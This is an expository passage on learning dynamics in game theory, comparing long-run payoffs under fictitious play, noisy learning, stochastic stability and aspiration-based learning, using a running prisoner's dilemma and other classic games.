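Ostrovski and van Strien asked how general the advantage over equilibrium is. They began with a family of games defined by a number β between 0 and 1, where β = 0 gives Shapley's game. The row player receives 1 for matching the column player's action and β for being one step ahead of it. The column player receives 1 for being one step ahead and loses β if the two match. In the only equilibrium, both players still choose each action with probability 1/3, which pays (1 + β)/3 to the row player and (1 − β)/3 to the column player.

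Fictitious play in this family can be chaotic, but comparing its payoffs with the equilibrium payoffs does not require knowing the path. Whichever action the column player chooses, the row player's three possible payoffs add up to 1 + β. Against any frequencies q, the row player's three actions therefore earn (1 + β)/3 on average, and the best of them earns at least that much, with equality only if q is the equilibrium. By the payoff identity, fictitious play gives the row player more than the equilibrium in the long run. The same argument with 1 − β works for the column player. The equilibrium is also the game's only correlated equilibrium, so the learners also outperform correlated equilibrium.

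The argument extends to any game with a unique equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Subtracting the column average from each of the row player's payoffs gives the row player a bonus or a fine that depends only on what the column player does, so it never changes which action is best. The row player's actions now have an average payoff of 0 against any q, so the equilibrium pays 0 and the best response pays more than 0 against any other q. If the column player's payoffs are adjusted in the same way, both players average more under fictitious play than in equilibrium, as long as their play is not itself in equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien prove this more geometrically. Games that differ only by such bonuses or fines and by a positive rescaling are called linearly equivalent, so every game of this kind has a linearly equivalent version with this property.

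Bonuses can also keep both players below the equilibrium payoff at all times, but only if the frequencies follow a cycle that stays on one side of the equilibrium in each player's strategy space. Ostrovski and van Strien randomly generated games with three actions per player, tested many starting points in each, and found one with such a cycle. The cycle has eight phases and seems to attract almost every path. Both players get 0 at equilibrium, but on the cycle the row player's average payoff oscillates around −0.5 and the column player's around −0.25.

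The row player's payoff in that game depends mostly on the column player's choice. Averaged over the row player's three actions, it is about −0.56 against the first column, −1.54 against the second and 2.05 against the third. Setting these averages to 0, and doing the same for the column player, does not change any path of play, but it turns the losing cycle into a winning one.

The running prisoner's dilemma shows the same thing without any cycle. In the payoff formula 1 + 3y − x, the term 3y is a bonus of this kind because it depends only on how often the opponent cooperates. Without this term, each player receives 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, whatever the other does. Fictitious play, the replicator dynamics and gradient ascent all take the same paths in both games and end in mutual defection, where each player gets 1. That is the highest possible payoff in the game without the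 bonus, but in the original game each player would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

Two games can therefore lead to the same predicted play but give the players very different payoffs. This matters in practice because theorists routinely remove such bonuses to simplify a game before they analyse the learning. However, removing them can change the predicted play under rules that respond to the bonuses, such as accumulated reinforcement.

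### How common losing games are

Ostrovski and van Strien had to search for their losing example, and they conjectured that such games are rare. They expect equilibrium to beat typical fictitious play for both players in at most 1% of games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They also conjectured that typical paths do better than equilibrium on average in most games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, in particular if each action has a different best response. Little work has followed up on these conjectures, and they appear to be still open. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games via the geometrical approach* (2024) reuses the losing example, but studies the shape of its paths rather than their payoffs.

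*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives the closest later result, which concerns equilibria that learners fail to reach. It compares each player's payoff with what its equilibrium strategy would have earned against the same play by the others, which removes the bonuses. So and Ma prove that if a mixed equilibrium is stable in a sense that holds across a broad class of learning rules, no small joint change of strategy can raise this adjusted payoff for every player. In Shapley's game, some small joint changes do raise it for both players, so the equilibrium is not stable in that sense, and the players would gain by leaving it. But the result covers only adjusted payoffs near the equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether players are better off cycling in the losing example, where the bonuses decide what they earn.

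## Learning with lasting noise: where play spends its time

The cycles in the previous section come from equations without noise, but for many learners noise never dies out. A learner with a constant step size still reacts to chance outcomes in each round after a million rounds, random shocks may disturb its payoffs, and it may occasionally choose an action by mistake. Play then usually does not converge, so theorists ask what share of the time it spends in each state.

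### Time shares and average payoffs

The occupation measure at time t gives the share of time up to t that play has spent in each region of the state space. If we draw the starting state from an invariant distribution, the state at every later time has that same distribution. The process is ergodic if it has only one invariant distribution and the occupation measure converges to it from every starting state.

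The average payoff of an ergodic process converges too. If u(x) is a player's expected payoff in state x, the long-run average payoff is the average of u(x) over the invariant distribution. This limit is the same in every run, so early luck doesn't affect it, unlike when play locks in.

The average payoff can differ from the payoff at the average state. *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (Hofbauer and Imhof, 2009) gives an example with a large population whose members choose A or B and meet at random. Both members of a pair receive 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Payoffs determine how fast each group grows, and independent random shocks of variance σ² per unit of time disturb both growth rates. On average each group makes up half the population, as in equilibrium, whatever σ is. But the shocks keep moving the population away from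 an even split, so only a share 1/(2 + σ²) of meetings pair an A with a B. The average payoff equals this share, which is 1/2 without noise and 1/3 when σ² = 1.

### Weak noise over a long time

When noise is very weak, one can either ignore it and study the long-run behaviour of the noiseless process, or fix the noise level, let time grow without bound, and then let the noise shrink to zero. These two approaches can give different average payoffs.

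For example, if the two tit-for-tat players described earlier start by cooperating, they average 3 without mistakes but 2 with mistakes, however rare. With a mistake probability of 0.001 per round, they cooperate for about 500 rounds before the first mistake, so someone who watched only the start would expect an average of 3.

The same thing can happen to learners. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, studies Cross's rule with a constant step size and strictly positive payoffs. In each round, a player trembles (picks an action at random) with a small probability λ. Without trembles, these learners lock in to one pure outcome, but trembles let them leave it. Chasparis proves that as λ goes to 0, the invariant distribution puts all its weight on pure outcomes. The weights come from a simpler Markov chain, in which one player trembles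 once and everyone then learns without trembling until play locks in again.

In the running game with 1 added to every payoff, the share of time play spends in each outcome depends on how often a single slip leads to a permanent change. With small steps, a slip into defection during mutual cooperation leads to a permanent change with probability about 0.37. If the other player already defects, the probability is about 0.80. A slip into cooperation almost never leads to a permanent change. Play therefore spends nearly all its time in mutual defection, and each player's average payoff is close to 1 on the original scale.

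In matching pennies, with 2 added to every payoff, the same learners spend nearly all their time at the four pure outcomes, split equally among them by symmetry. Under the mean-field equation, they would circle the mixed equilibrium instead. In this game the two predictions happen to give the same average payoff, which is 0 before the 2 is added.

### Noise around a cycle and around a stable point

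Lotidis and colleagues illustrate the effect of lasting noise with two minimal games. In each game, player 1 chooses a real number x₁ and player 2 chooses a real number x₂. Each player keeps moving their number in the direction that raises their own payoff, while independent random shocks of strength σ disturb both numbers. Both games are zero-sum, and their only equilibrium is x₁ = x₂ = 0.

In the bilinear saddle, the first player receives −x₁x₂ and the second receives x₁x₂. Without noise, play circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With noise, the mean squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time, because a small step in a random direction increases the squared distance on average and nothing pulls play back. If σ is 0.1 and play starts at distance 1, the mean squared distance doubles after 50 units of time, or about eight trips around the equilibrium.

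Play comes closer to the equilibrium again with probability 1, but the expected time until it does is infinite. The process has no invariant distribution, since play spreads out ever more widely. The players' average payoffs also keep fluctuating, by amounts of order σ².

In the quadratic saddle, the first player receives (x₂² − x₁²)/2 and the second receives the opposite. Each player now does best by choosing 0, whatever the other does, and learning pulls it back toward 0. The mean squared distance from equilibrium converges to σ². The invariant distribution is a bell curve around the equilibrium, so play is within σ of it about 63% of the time and within 2σ about 98% of the time. Each player loses σ²/4 on average by deviating from 0 and gains σ²/4 because the opponent deviates, so both average payoffs are 0, as in equilibrium.

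Lotidis and colleagues extend the contrast to larger classes of games and to follow-the-regularized-leader with noise. The classes are defined by comparing any two combinations of actions and summing, over the players, the change in each player's action times the change in the slope of its payoff. In a strongly monotone game, this sum is at most −μ times the squared distance between the two combinations, for some positive μ. In a null-monotone game, such as the bilinear saddle, it is always zero.

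In a null-monotone game with an interior equilibrium, noise in continuous time makes play drift away from the equilibrium. The expected time for play to come closer again is infinite, and no limiting distribution exists. In a strongly monotone game, play reaches the neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite expected time. If the equilibrium is interior, play spends at least a fraction 1 − r₀²/r² of its time within a distance r of it, where r₀ is proportional to the strength of the noise.

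For learners who act in rounds with a constant step size γ, r₀ is proportional to √γ. Cutting γ to a quarter halves r₀, but the bound on the expected time to reach a region half as wide becomes 16 times larger. In null-monotone games, Lotidis and colleagues prove for such learners only that a measure of distance from equilibrium grows without bound on average. They conjecture that waiting-time results like those in continuous time also hold for these learners.

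The favourable result does not apply to mixed strategies in games with finitely many actions, because a player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities. If only that player changes its strategy, the sum above is zero, so the game cannot be strongly monotone. Strong monotonicity is more common when players choose quantities or prices from a continuous range, as in the example of the two firms choosing how much to produce. Two-player zero-sum games with mixed strategies are null-monotone.

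### Noisy versions of the replicator dynamics

The study of such processes in games began with models inspired by biology. Dean Foster and Peyton Young added noise to the replicator dynamics in 1990, and in 1992 Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris proposed a widely used version in which each group in a population grows at a rate equal to its payoff plus a random shock.

These shocks lower long-run growth even though they average zero. A group that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends up 1% smaller. In the continuous model, shocks of variance σ² reduce the long-run growth rate by σ²/2. Hofbauer and Imhof therefore subtract half the variance of each action's shocks from all its payoffs. They prove that if the time averages of the population shares converge, the limit is a Nash equilibrium of this modified game.

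Random shocks can reverse the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, as Imhof (2005) showed in *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics*. In the running game, defection always pays 1 more than cooperation. If the variance of the defectors' shocks exceeds that of the cooperators' shocks by more than 2, the defectors' disadvantage from the shocks outweighs this gain, so they die out with probability 1 and the average payoff tends to 3. If the difference is below 2, the cooperators die out and the average payoff tends to 1.

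This result depends on shocks to the growth of groups. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies learners who add up noisy payoff observations and respond to the totals. Without noise, exponential learners of this kind follow the same replicator equation as the population. With noise, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities changes at a rate equal to their payoff difference plus a shock that averages zero, with no correction for the variance. Dominated actions therefore die out however strong the noise is. In the running game, two such learners both end up defecting and average a payoff of 1, even with shocks that would make a population cooperate.

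Weak noise usually has little effect on where play spends its time when the noiseless dynamics have an interior attractor. *Robust permanence and impermanence for stochastic replicator dynamics* (2008) covers dynamics that keep every group's share away from zero. With weak noise, these dynamics have a single ergodic distribution, concentrated near the largest interior attractor.

Zero-sum games have no such attractor. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, prove that with noise of any strength, every invariant distribution puts all its weight on pure outcomes. This holds even in matching pennies, whose only equilibrium is fully mixed. Play drifts outward to the boundary of the strategy space, where the players almost always use nearly pure strategies.

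The theorem alone does not determine the average payoffs in matching pennies. Each corner is a rest point, so any weighting of the four corners is invariant, and these weightings can give the first player any average between −1 and 1. Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove that if learners with noisy observations respond less and less strongly to their running totals at a suitable rate, their regret vanishes. Each learner's average payoff then converges to the value of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies.

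### Rare mistakes and resistance trees

An asymptotically stable state recovers from a single small disturbance. *The Role of Opportunistic Punishment in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2010) recounts Young's 1993 objection that this criterion treats shocks as isolated events. If players keep making mistakes, several will eventually coincide and carry play from one stable state to another. How long play stays in each state then depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave.

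Suppose that play leaves state A with probability e² per round, because that takes two mistakes at once, and leaves state B with probability e. In the long run, play must move from A to B as often as from B to A. If it spends a share p of the time in A, then

p × e² = (1 − p) × e, so p = 1/(1 + e).

With e = 0.01, play spends about 99% of the time in A. If the payoff per round were 1 in A and 3 in B, the average payoff would be about 1.02. As e goes to 0, the share of time in A goes to 1, whereas without mistakes play would stay in its starting state forever.

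A state is stochastically stable if its probability under the invariant distribution has a positive limit as the chance of mistakes, e, goes to zero. In this example, only A is stochastically stable. With more states, Young's method uses the resistance of each move, which is the number r such that the move's probability is of order eʳ. Roughly, r is the number of mistakes the move requires.

The method starts from the states or cycles in which play can settle when nobody makes mistakes. A tree rooted at one of them contains one move out of each of the others, chosen so that following the moves always leads to the root. The stochastically stable states are those at the roots of the trees with the lowest total resistance. This works because a state's invariant probability is proportional to a sum over all trees rooted at it, where each tree contributes the product of its moves' probabilities.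 When e is small, the lowest-resistance trees dominate the sum. In the two-state example, the tree rooted at A has resistance 1 and the tree rooted at B has resistance 2, so A is stochastically stable.

The state that is hardest to leave need not be the one where play spends most of its time. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. Moving between B and C takes one mistake, leaving A takes three, and reaching A from B or C takes four. The smallest tree rooted at A then requires 1 + 4 = 5 mistakes, while the smallest trees rooted at B and C each require 1 + 3 = 4. Play therefore spends almost all its time in B and C, although each is much easier to leave than A. With e = 0.01, play is in A only about 0.5% of the time.

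Resistances alone do not always determine the payoffs. The two tit-for-tat players, for example, can settle into constant cooperation, constant defection, or taking turns. A single mistake moves them from either constant pattern to taking turns, or from taking turns to one of the constant patterns. The lowest-resistance tree for every state has resistance 2, so all three patterns are stochastically stable. Under the actual transition probabilities, the players take turns half the time and spend a quarter of the time in each constant pattern, so their average payoff is 2.

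### Different mistakes select different equilibria

Which equilibrium is selected depends on how players' mistakes arise. In the stag hunt, two players choose between stag and hare. Hare gives a payoff of 3 whatever the other player does, while stag gives 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare.

Suppose ten people play this game against random members of their group. In each round everyone chooses the best response to the group's choices in the previous round, except that each person makes a mistake with probability e. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied models of this kind in 1993. Stag is the best response if more than three quarters of the group chose it, so it takes eight simultaneous mistakes to move everyone from hare to stag but only three to move them back. The state in which everyone chooses hare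 is therefore stochastically stable, and the average payoff tends to 3 as mistakes become rare.

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) describes learners who select stag. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and mostly plays the best response to it for a long block of rounds. At the end of the block, the player may test the belief statistically against what the others did. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If not, the player still draws a new belief with probability ξ^f(U), where ξ is a small number, U is the payoff the player expects, and f is increasing. Players who expect low payoffs therefore experiment more often.

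When ξ is small, only approximate Nash equilibria last, since beliefs that do not match the others' play soon fail a test. Play leaves an equilibrium only if a player experiments. The player with the lowest f(U) is the most likely to experiment, so that value is the resistance of leaving. The experimenter's new behaviour can then make everyone else's tests fail, after which they all draw new beliefs and may land in any other equilibrium without further resistance. The total resistance of each tree therefore includes the resistance of leaving every equilibrium except its root, and the tree with the least total resistance is rooted at the equilibrium that is hardest to leave. Yang and Wu conclude that learning selects the approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(U) is as high as possible.

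If f(U) = U for both players, leaving stag has resistance 4 and leaving hare has resistance 3, so the learners end up choosing stag almost all the time and each averages close to 4. The rule works in general finite games, but it can select only outcomes close to an equilibrium. In the running prisoner's dilemma, it leads to mutual defection and an average payoff close to 1.

A player can also use f to influence which equilibrium is selected. Yang and Wu consider two players who both want to go to the same event. Each receives 0 if they go to different ones. If both choose the opera, the first player receives 2 and the second 1, and if both choose football, the payoffs are reversed. With f(U) = U for both, the two pure equilibria are equally stable. If the second player uses f(U) = U − 0.1, it experiments slightly more often at every payoff, which makes the opera easier to leave. Both players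 then choose football almost all the time, and the second player averages close to 2. The first player could reverse this by subtracting more than 0.1 in its own f.

### How long selection takes

Stochastic stability describes behaviour in the very long run, which can take an enormous number of rounds to reach. In the group of ten with e = 0.01, everyone choosing stag lasts about 8,800 rounds on average before enough mistakes coincide to end it. Everyone choosing hare lasts about 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds, or about seven million years at one round per second. A group that starts with stag may therefore reach the predicted outcome in a reasonable time, but it would take millions of years if leaving stag required as many simultaneous mistakes as leaving hare does.

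As mistakes become rarer, the long-run prediction becomes more precise but takes longer to hold. With e = 0.001, the ten people would keep choosing stag for about 8.4 million rounds on average, earning 4 per round for most of that time, although the predicted long-run average is 3.

Yang and Wu's learners face similar delays. With ξ = 0.01, a player who expects 3 from hare has a one-in-a-million chance of experimenting in each block. Each block must also be long enough for the tests to be almost error-free. Players draw beliefs from a finite grid, and Yang and Wu's conditions require more than 22 million grid steps to guarantee equilibria accurate to within 0.1 in the stag hunt. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a coarser grid could work. Even so, two players who start with hare could keep earning 3 for millions of blocks before they first try stag together.

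## Learners who judge payoffs against an aspiration

An aspiration learner becomes more likely to repeat an action whose payoff met its aspiration level and less likely to repeat one whose payoff fell short. Herbert Simon, who began this line of research in the 1950s, called this behaviour satisficing, because the player looks for a good enough action rather than the best one.

Accumulated reinforcement, regret minimisation and fictitious play lead to an average payoff of 1 in the running prisoner's dilemma example. Aspiration learners often end up cooperating and averaging 3, although they see only their own payoffs and do not plan ahead.

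### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published the classic version of this rule in 1955, as a model from mathematical psychology. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a variant to social dilemmas in 2002, and Izquierdo and colleagues analysed that variant. Each player has an aspiration A and a learning rate l between 0 and 1. After receiving a payoff u, the player calculates a stimulus

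s = (u − A) / (largest possible distance between a payoff and A),

which lies between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the action just chosen, the new probability is

- p + l·s·(1 − p) if s is positive or zero,
- p + l·s·p if s is negative.

When the aspiration is below every payoff, all stimuli are positive and the rule works like Cross's rule. Negative stimuli are what make the difference. With an aspiration of 2, the running game gives the following stimuli:

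| Own action | Other's action | Payoff | Stimulus | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | Moves towards 1 by a fraction l/2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 | Falls by a fraction l |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 | Falls by a fraction l |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | −0.5 | Moves towards 1 by a fraction l/2 |

Both players therefore become more likely to cooperate when their choices match and less likely when their choices differ. With l = 1/2 and a starting probability of 0.5, a match raises each player's probability of cooperating to 0.625, and a mismatch lowers it to 0.25. Any gap between their probabilities shrinks in every round.

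### Where the expected motion stops

Suppose both players cooperate with probability p. Their choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected change in p, divided by l, is

½(1 − p)[p² + (1 − p)²] − 2p²(1 − p) = ½(1 − p)[(1 − p)² − 3p²].

This expression is zero when p = 1 and when 1 − p = √3·p, which gives p = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37. It is positive below that point and negative between there and 1, so under the mean-field equation p moves towards 0.37 from either side. Each player's expected payoff at that point is 1 + 2p = √3 ≈ 1.73.

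Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium. They required only that the expected change be zero and that players face both reward and punishment. Izquierdo and colleagues found that small deviations grow from some points that meet this definition, so they required the point to be asymptotically stable under the mean-field equation.

A self-reinforcing equilibrium, by contrast, is a pure outcome that gives both players a positive stimulus. Mutual cooperation is the only one in the running game with an aspiration of 2. Players who cooperate with probability 1 receive 3 in every round, so they keep cooperating. "Equilibrium" here describes the learning process, since either player could still gain 1 in a single round by defecting.

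The expected motion is misleading near mutual cooperation, because it can be away from cooperation even when the most likely move is towards it. Suppose l = 1/2 and both players cooperate with probability p = 0.9. Their choices match with probability 0.82, in which case p rises to 0.925. Otherwise p drops to 0.45. The expected new value of p is therefore 0.84, which is below 0.9. Each further match makes a mismatch less likely, and the probability that neither player ever defects again, starting from p = 0.9, is about 44%.

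If a mismatch occurs, the players get another chance later. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) show in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* that the long-run behaviour of the rule cannot in general be inferred from its mean-field equation. Apart from special cases, play converges to a self-reinforcing equilibrium whenever the game has one, and otherwise settles into a distribution that does not depend on the starting point. The players' payoffs then depend on which outcomes satisfy both of them.

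| Both players' aspiration | Outcomes that satisfy both | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Depends on where play locks in |
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 3 or 1, depending on chance |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | 3 |
| Between 3 and 4 | None | About 1.86 for an aspiration of 3.5 and a small learning rate |

Players who want slightly more than mutual cooperation pays therefore get much less. Whenever both cooperate, they become dissatisfied and drift away again.

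### How long cooperation takes

With an aspiration of 2, both players are certain to cooperate eventually, but the time this takes depends heavily on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of two learning rates, starting each player with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. With l = 1/2, both players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

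Most of this gap comes from the difference in the probability of an unbroken run of matching choices. If both players start at 0.37 and l = 1/2, each match closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, and the probability that their choices match in every later round is about 1.8%. A failed attempt lasts only a few rounds, so the players soon succeed. With l = 1/16, each match closes only 1/32 of the distance, so the players must match through many more rounds in which they could easily mismatch, and the probability falls to about 2 in 10¹⁵. Counting routes with a few mismatches raises these probabilities, but with l = 1/16 there was still no visible move to cooperation within two million rounds.

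Izquierdo and colleagues use Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson's names for the stages of such a process. In the medium run, play follows the mean-field equation, which with l = 1/16 takes players from 0.5 to within 0.01 of 0.37 in about 40 rounds. In the long run, play lingers near the first equilibrium it reaches, and each player's payoff averages about 1.73. The ultralong run begins when the limiting behaviour describes play well. Here that behaviour is mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3. For fast learners, the three stages merge.

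The distinction also explains a puzzling result in Macy and Flache's simulations, where up to 100% of runs locked into mutual cooperation. Under the rule as specified, a probability strictly between 0 and 1 can never reach 1 in finitely many rounds, so, as Izquierdo and colleagues point out, a simulation can reach exactly 1 only by departing from the rule, for example through rounding errors.

### Slips

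Izquierdo and colleagues report that if players sometimes choose the wrong action by mistake, the process has a single long-run distribution in every game with two players and two actions, except when payoffs never vary. Permanent cooperation is then no longer possible in the running example. With an aspiration of 2, a learning rate of l = 1/2 and a mistake probability of 0.001, play returns quickly to cooperation after each unilateral defection. With l = 1/4, the probability of cooperating usually stays near 0.37 for a long time before it recovers, so the same mistakes harm slower learners more.

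Mistakes can lower payoffs much more when aspirations are low. With an aspiration of 0.5, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the players. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated this case with l = 1/2 and an initial cooperation probability of 0.9. Without mistakes, about 70% of runs ended in mutual cooperation and 30% in mutual defection, so the expected long-run payoff was about 2.4. The simulations suggest that only mutual defection is stochastically stable when players make mistakes, which would bring the long-run average down to 1 as mistakes become rare.

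One mistake is enough to end mutual cooperation, whereas mutual defection ends only if both players make a mistake at once. A player who defects by mistake during mutual cooperation receives 4, the strongest possible stimulus, and its probability of defecting jumps from almost 0 to about 0.5. The other player receives 0 and also becomes less cooperative. During mutual defection, a player who cooperates by mistake receives 0 and returns to defecting, while the other player earns 4 and becomes even more likely to defect.

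### Aspirations that must match earnings

A player who aspires to 2 and earns 3 in every round would probably start to expect more. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) therefore requires equilibrium aspirations to be consistent, meaning equal to the long-run average payoffs they produce. Players keep their aspirations fixed while they learn.

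Requiring aspirations to be consistent with average payoffs rules out almost no outcomes by itself. If mutual defection gives each player 1 and both aspire to exactly 1, they can defect forever and stay satisfied, as can players at any other pure outcome whose payoffs match their aspirations. Bendor and colleagues therefore add trembles, in which a player occasionally restarts with a randomly drawn strategy, and take the limit as trembles become rare. The stricter version of their concept requires aspirations to equal average payoffs at each small tremble probability as well as in the limit, and the weaker version requires this only in the limit.

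In the running game, a common aspiration of 2 is not consistent, because it leads to mutual cooperation and a payoff of 3. The same is true of every common aspiration strictly between 1 and 3. Mutual cooperation passes even the stricter test. If both players aspire to almost 3 and one tries defecting, it receives 4 and continues, while the other receives 0 and soon starts defecting too. Both then receive 1, far below their aspirations, so they become willing to try cooperating again, and once they cooperate at the same time, they keep doing so. To an observer, this might look like grim trigger with forgiveness, though neither player has considered the other's reaction.

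Mutual defection also survives, at least under the weaker version. If both players aspire to 1, one tremble is enough to leave mutual cooperation but leaving mutual defection requires two, as in the simulations with an aspiration of 0.5.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (2001), give a general characterisation for two-player games. Their players keep their aspirations fixed for many plays, then adjust them towards the average payoff they received, and repeat this process indefinitely. A pure steady state is a pair of actions, with matching aspirations, at which this process can settle despite small random disturbances. The result has two halves:

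- Every pure steady state gives each player at least what it can guarantee by itself, and it is either Pareto-efficient or a protected Nash equilibrium.
- Every Pareto-efficient pair of actions that gives both players strictly more than they can guarantee is a pure steady state, and so is every strict protected Nash equilibrium. The process converges to each of them from a non-negligible set of initial aspirations.

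An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998) explain in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* that a strict Nash equilibrium is protected if one player's deviation cannot hurt the other. In the running game, mutual defection is protected because a player who defects gets 4 instead of 1 if the other deviates. The outcome in which only one player defects is Pareto-efficient, but it gives the cooperator 0, less than the 1 that player can guarantee by defecting. The pure steady states therefore give both players 3 or both players 1, and initial aspirations help determine which one the players reach.

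Protection matters because a player who is not hurt by the other's switch has no reason to change action. In the stag hunt discussed earlier, hare gives 3 whatever the other player does. If both choose hare and one switches to stag, the other still gets 3 and is satisfied, while the one who switched gets 0 and goes back. Both choosing hare is therefore a protected equilibrium. Now suppose hare gives only 2 when the other player chooses stag. A switch to stag then hurts both players, and both may start to search until they both choose stag and get 4 each. That outcome is the only pure steady state in this version.

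The same reasoning favours collusion between firms. Bendor and colleagues find that, in standard models where firms without capacity limits choose quantities or prices, the only pure outcomes that last are maximally collusive. The two firms with unit costs of 1/2 earn 1/36 each in equilibrium. If they split the collusive profit equally, they would earn 1/32 each without communication or agreement.

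### Aspirations that move during play

Rajeeva Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Fernando Vega-Redondo published a model in 1998 in which each player's aspiration changes every round to a weighted average of its old value and the player's latest payoff. A player switches action only if its payoff was below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Occasional random shocks also change the aspirations. According to Ray's summary in *Aspirations and Behavioral*, an annotated list of publications, both players must ultimately cooperate most of the time if aspirations change slowly enough and shocks are rare enough. Their average payoffs in the running game are then close to 3.

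Mutual defection no longer lasts because a shock can make a player dissatisfied with it. Suppose both players defect, earn 1 each and aspire to 1, and a shock raises one player's aspiration to 1.2. That player eventually tries cooperating, which gives the other player 4 and raises that player's aspiration above 1. When both defect again, neither is satisfied with 1. They may eventually both switch to cooperation in the same round, and the payoff of 3 satisfies both.

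Mutual cooperation recovers from the same kind of shock as long as aspirations move slowly. Suppose a shock makes one player defect, and both end up defecting with aspirations near 3. If each new payoff has a weight of 0.01, ten rounds of mutual defection lower an aspiration of 3 only to about 2.81, so the players keep searching for something better. With a weight of 0.5, ten such rounds lower it to 1.002, and the players have little reason to search because they are almost content with the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

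In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) correct this model and extend it to any number of players and actions. They prove that in a broad class of coordination games, the share of rounds in which players choose the best outcome for everyone can be made as close to 1 as desired by updating aspirations more slowly. One condition is that every inferior equilibrium allows deviations that hurt the players involved. With two players, this excludes protected equilibria, so the theorem covers the stag hunt in which hare pays 2 against stag but not the one in which it always pays 3. The theorem does not apply to the running prisoner's dilemma, where no single outcome is best for both players.

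Chasparis and colleagues also study games in which players want to take turns, such as sharing a radio channel that only one player can use at a time. In symmetric games of this kind, the learners end up receiving the good payoff equally often, so their average payoffs are equal, although a fixed pattern of play would favour one of them.

### The running average as an aspiration

In *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (Cho and Matsui, 2005), each player's aspiration is the average of its own payoffs so far. The player repeats its action if the latest payoff exceeds this average, and otherwise switches with some positive probability. No separate updating speed is needed, because round n changes the average by at most an amount of order 1/n.

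This makes stochastic approximation applicable. The players' actions change quickly while their averages hardly move, so for any pair of averages a, the actions form a Markov chain with four states. Let U(a) be the pair of expected payoffs under that chain's invariant distribution. On a clock where round n lasts 1/n, the mean-field equation is

da/dt = U(a) − a.

The averages move towards whatever the players currently earn when they use those averages as aspirations.

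Cho and Matsui characterise the limits for all symmetric games with two players and two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate in the limit if and only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that a dissatisfied player switches with probability 1/2 and a satisfied one never does, and that both players' averages have risen slightly above 3. Mutual cooperation then no longer satisfies either player, and the chain spends 1/8 of its time in mutual cooperation, 3/8 in mutual defection and 1/4 in each of the two mixed outcomes.

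In the running game, this gives each player an average payoff of (3 + 3×1 + 2×4 + 2×0)/8 = 1.75, which pulls the averages back below 3, where mutual cooperation satisfies both players again. If defecting against a cooperator gave 10 instead of 4, the same chain would give an average of 3.25, so the averages would stay above 3 and the players would keep switching. In this version, the behaviour changes when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator reaches 9, but that figure depends on the switching probability.

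Arieli and Babichenko (2011), in *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary*, use a similar rule for games with any number of actions. A player keeps its action if the payoff exceeds its average by at least a small amount ε, and otherwise draws a new action at random. By itself, this can go wrong. In the following game, play can cycle through all four cells, because in each cell one of the players is below its average:

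| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Both players then average 1.5, although alternating between the two cells in the bottom row would give them 2 each.

To remedy this, Arieli and Babichenko apply the rule to blocks of k rounds. A player follows a fixed plan for k rounds, then compares its average payoff in the block with its overall average to decide whether to keep the plan or draw a new one. They prove that for almost all two-player games and large enough k, the average payoffs converge to a neighbourhood of the Pareto-efficient boundary, and each player gets at least almost as much as it can guarantee itself.

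The theorem does not guarantee any speed of convergence. For the running game, the bound on the block length that prevents harmful cycles is about 69 rounds. With blocks of that length, a dissatisfied player draws at random from 2⁶⁹ plans, or about 6 × 10²⁰. Shorter blocks might work, but the bound gives no reason to expect quick convergence.

### Why the models disagree

In the running game, Bendor and colleagues' learners can end up with a payoff of 3 or 1, Karandikar and colleagues' learners can end up with close to 3, and Bush-Mosteller learners who aspire to 2 can average 1.73 for millions of rounds. Much of the difference comes from whether the random disturbances affect strategies or aspirations. Mutual defection survives disturbances to strategies, because a player who aspires to 1 and accidentally cooperates against a defector receives 0 and returns to defecting. Disturbances to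 aspirations undermine it, because a player whose aspiration accidentally rises above 1 becomes dissatisfied with defection itself and keeps searching.

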